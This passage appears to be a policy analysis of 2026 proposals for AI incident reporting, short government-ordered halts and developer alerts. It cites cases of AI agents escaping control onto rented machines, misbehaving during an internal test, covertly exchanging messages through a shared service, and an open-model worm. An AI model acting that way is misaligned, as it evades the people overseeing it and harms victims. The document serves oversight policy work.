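Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of certain disasters to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California's recommendations would have licensed auditors give state regulators their findings unredacted, as UA.News reports, and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Neither proposal seems to put a duty on cloud hosts, even though a host may be the only outsider able to see an escaped agent running on rented machines.

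Victims may object to being legally required to report an attack by somebody else's model, and many wouldn't know that an AI was involved. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from the start but had no reason to suspect an AI. A law could limit the duty to organizations that already have to report serious cyberattacks and ask them only to forward those reports. Everyone else could report voluntarily.

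For openly published models, outside reports may be the only ones available. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new regulation, call for independent reporting on open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. The developer of such a model may never learn of this use and can't recall the copies. Reports from victims could still help network owners block the worm, but they couldn't lead to a full halt.

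### A duty officer who can order a short halt

In the 60-hour example, the first notice arrives at midnight and an official reads it nine hours later. An officer on duty who read it by hour 17 and could stop the test by hour 18 would prevent 70% of the theft, compared with 52% when an official reads it in the morning and the company then agrees to stop.

After questioning the developer's engineer by phone, the officer could have the power to halt one model or test for 24 hours. The order would then expire unless a senior official extended it and gave written reasons. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the halt would stay in effect in the meantime. Because a short pause does little harm, fairly weak evidence could justify it.

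California's proposed shutdown power comes closest to letting reports help stop a system, but using it would require compelling evidence. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, UA.News reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a mandatory regime that treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like nuclear power and aviation. That regime would cover models only after deployment, so it would miss incidents like the one at OpenAI, which began in an internal test.

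Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to order a halt. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, near-term and above the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

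Anthropic has an interest in such limits, since the June order took two of its models offline. But that order, which the government never publicly explained, shows why the limits may be needed. A night officer with little information could halt a model without good reason or act under political pressure. A judge would guard better against abuse but would be too slow for a short incident. In the 60-hour case, a ruling two days after the midnight notice would come at hour 64, after the theft was complete.

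An order that expires after a day is a reasonable compromise, because the judge can review it while the model is stopped. The power would be easiest to justify for internal tests. For a public service, the officer might have to start with a narrower measure, such as blocking the model from taking actions on outside systems.

### Warning other developers

One developer's report can reveal a weakness that others share. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, developers quickly found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed. But OpenAI chose to publish, and a confidential report would not have warned other developers.

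The office that receives incident reports could send each developer a short alert that leaves out the reporting company's name and describes what to look for, such as agents using a shared software service to exchange messages. Each developer would have to search its own logs and reply by a set date. If several found the same problem, the office could ask all of them to pause that type of test. The alerts would let other companies detect the problem earlier, which no reporting window can do.

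Arnold and Llerena recommend giving governments the power to pass information to vulnerable companies. Stanford Law School notes that SB 53 doesn't require developers to join an information-sharing body. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, the leading developers' voluntary information-sharing agreement doesn't clearly cover a model that misbehaves on its own during an internal test.

Companies will fear that alerts give away trade secrets or give attackers a method. The office can reduce both risks by describing the signs of a problem but not the flaw that caused it. For example, an alert that tells companies to check their logs for messages between agents reveals little to a competitor.

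A pact between companies could achieve some of this without a law. On September 4, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, urged AI companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the framework would not replace legislation, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. A pact could commit companies to warn one another and to pause similar tests together, which would ease their fear of losing ground by stopping alone. No such pact appears to exist yet.

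### Where the proposals stand

None of the main proposals had changed a reporting law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, August 21 | SB 53 would cover models in training and evaluation | Not adopted |
| Super Intelligence Force statement, October | Developers would disclose incidents immediately | Officials are designing a reporting process |
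| Federal key practices, October 16 | Shutdown policies, and reports of control incidents and near misses | Published, voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported November 5 | Evaluators would report within 72 hours, and a judge could order a halt | Private draft |
| California's recommendations, November 18 | 48-hour window, broader reporting and a state shutdown power | Not binding, awaiting legislation |

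Hoefer writes that the White House force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the federal process. It isn't clear what would happen to a developer that failed to disclose an incident, since no federal statute appears to require disclosure.

California's legislators can start introducing bills on December 7. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reports.

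A House bill introduced on June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such reports could warn officials before any incident occurs. A bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers, including contractors, is still pending after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track it in September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January.

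Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for ideas such as mandatory kill switches, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. States may move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But a federal law could override state rules. Anthropic's draft would do this to some rules on incident reporting, possibly including a new 48-hour limit in California.
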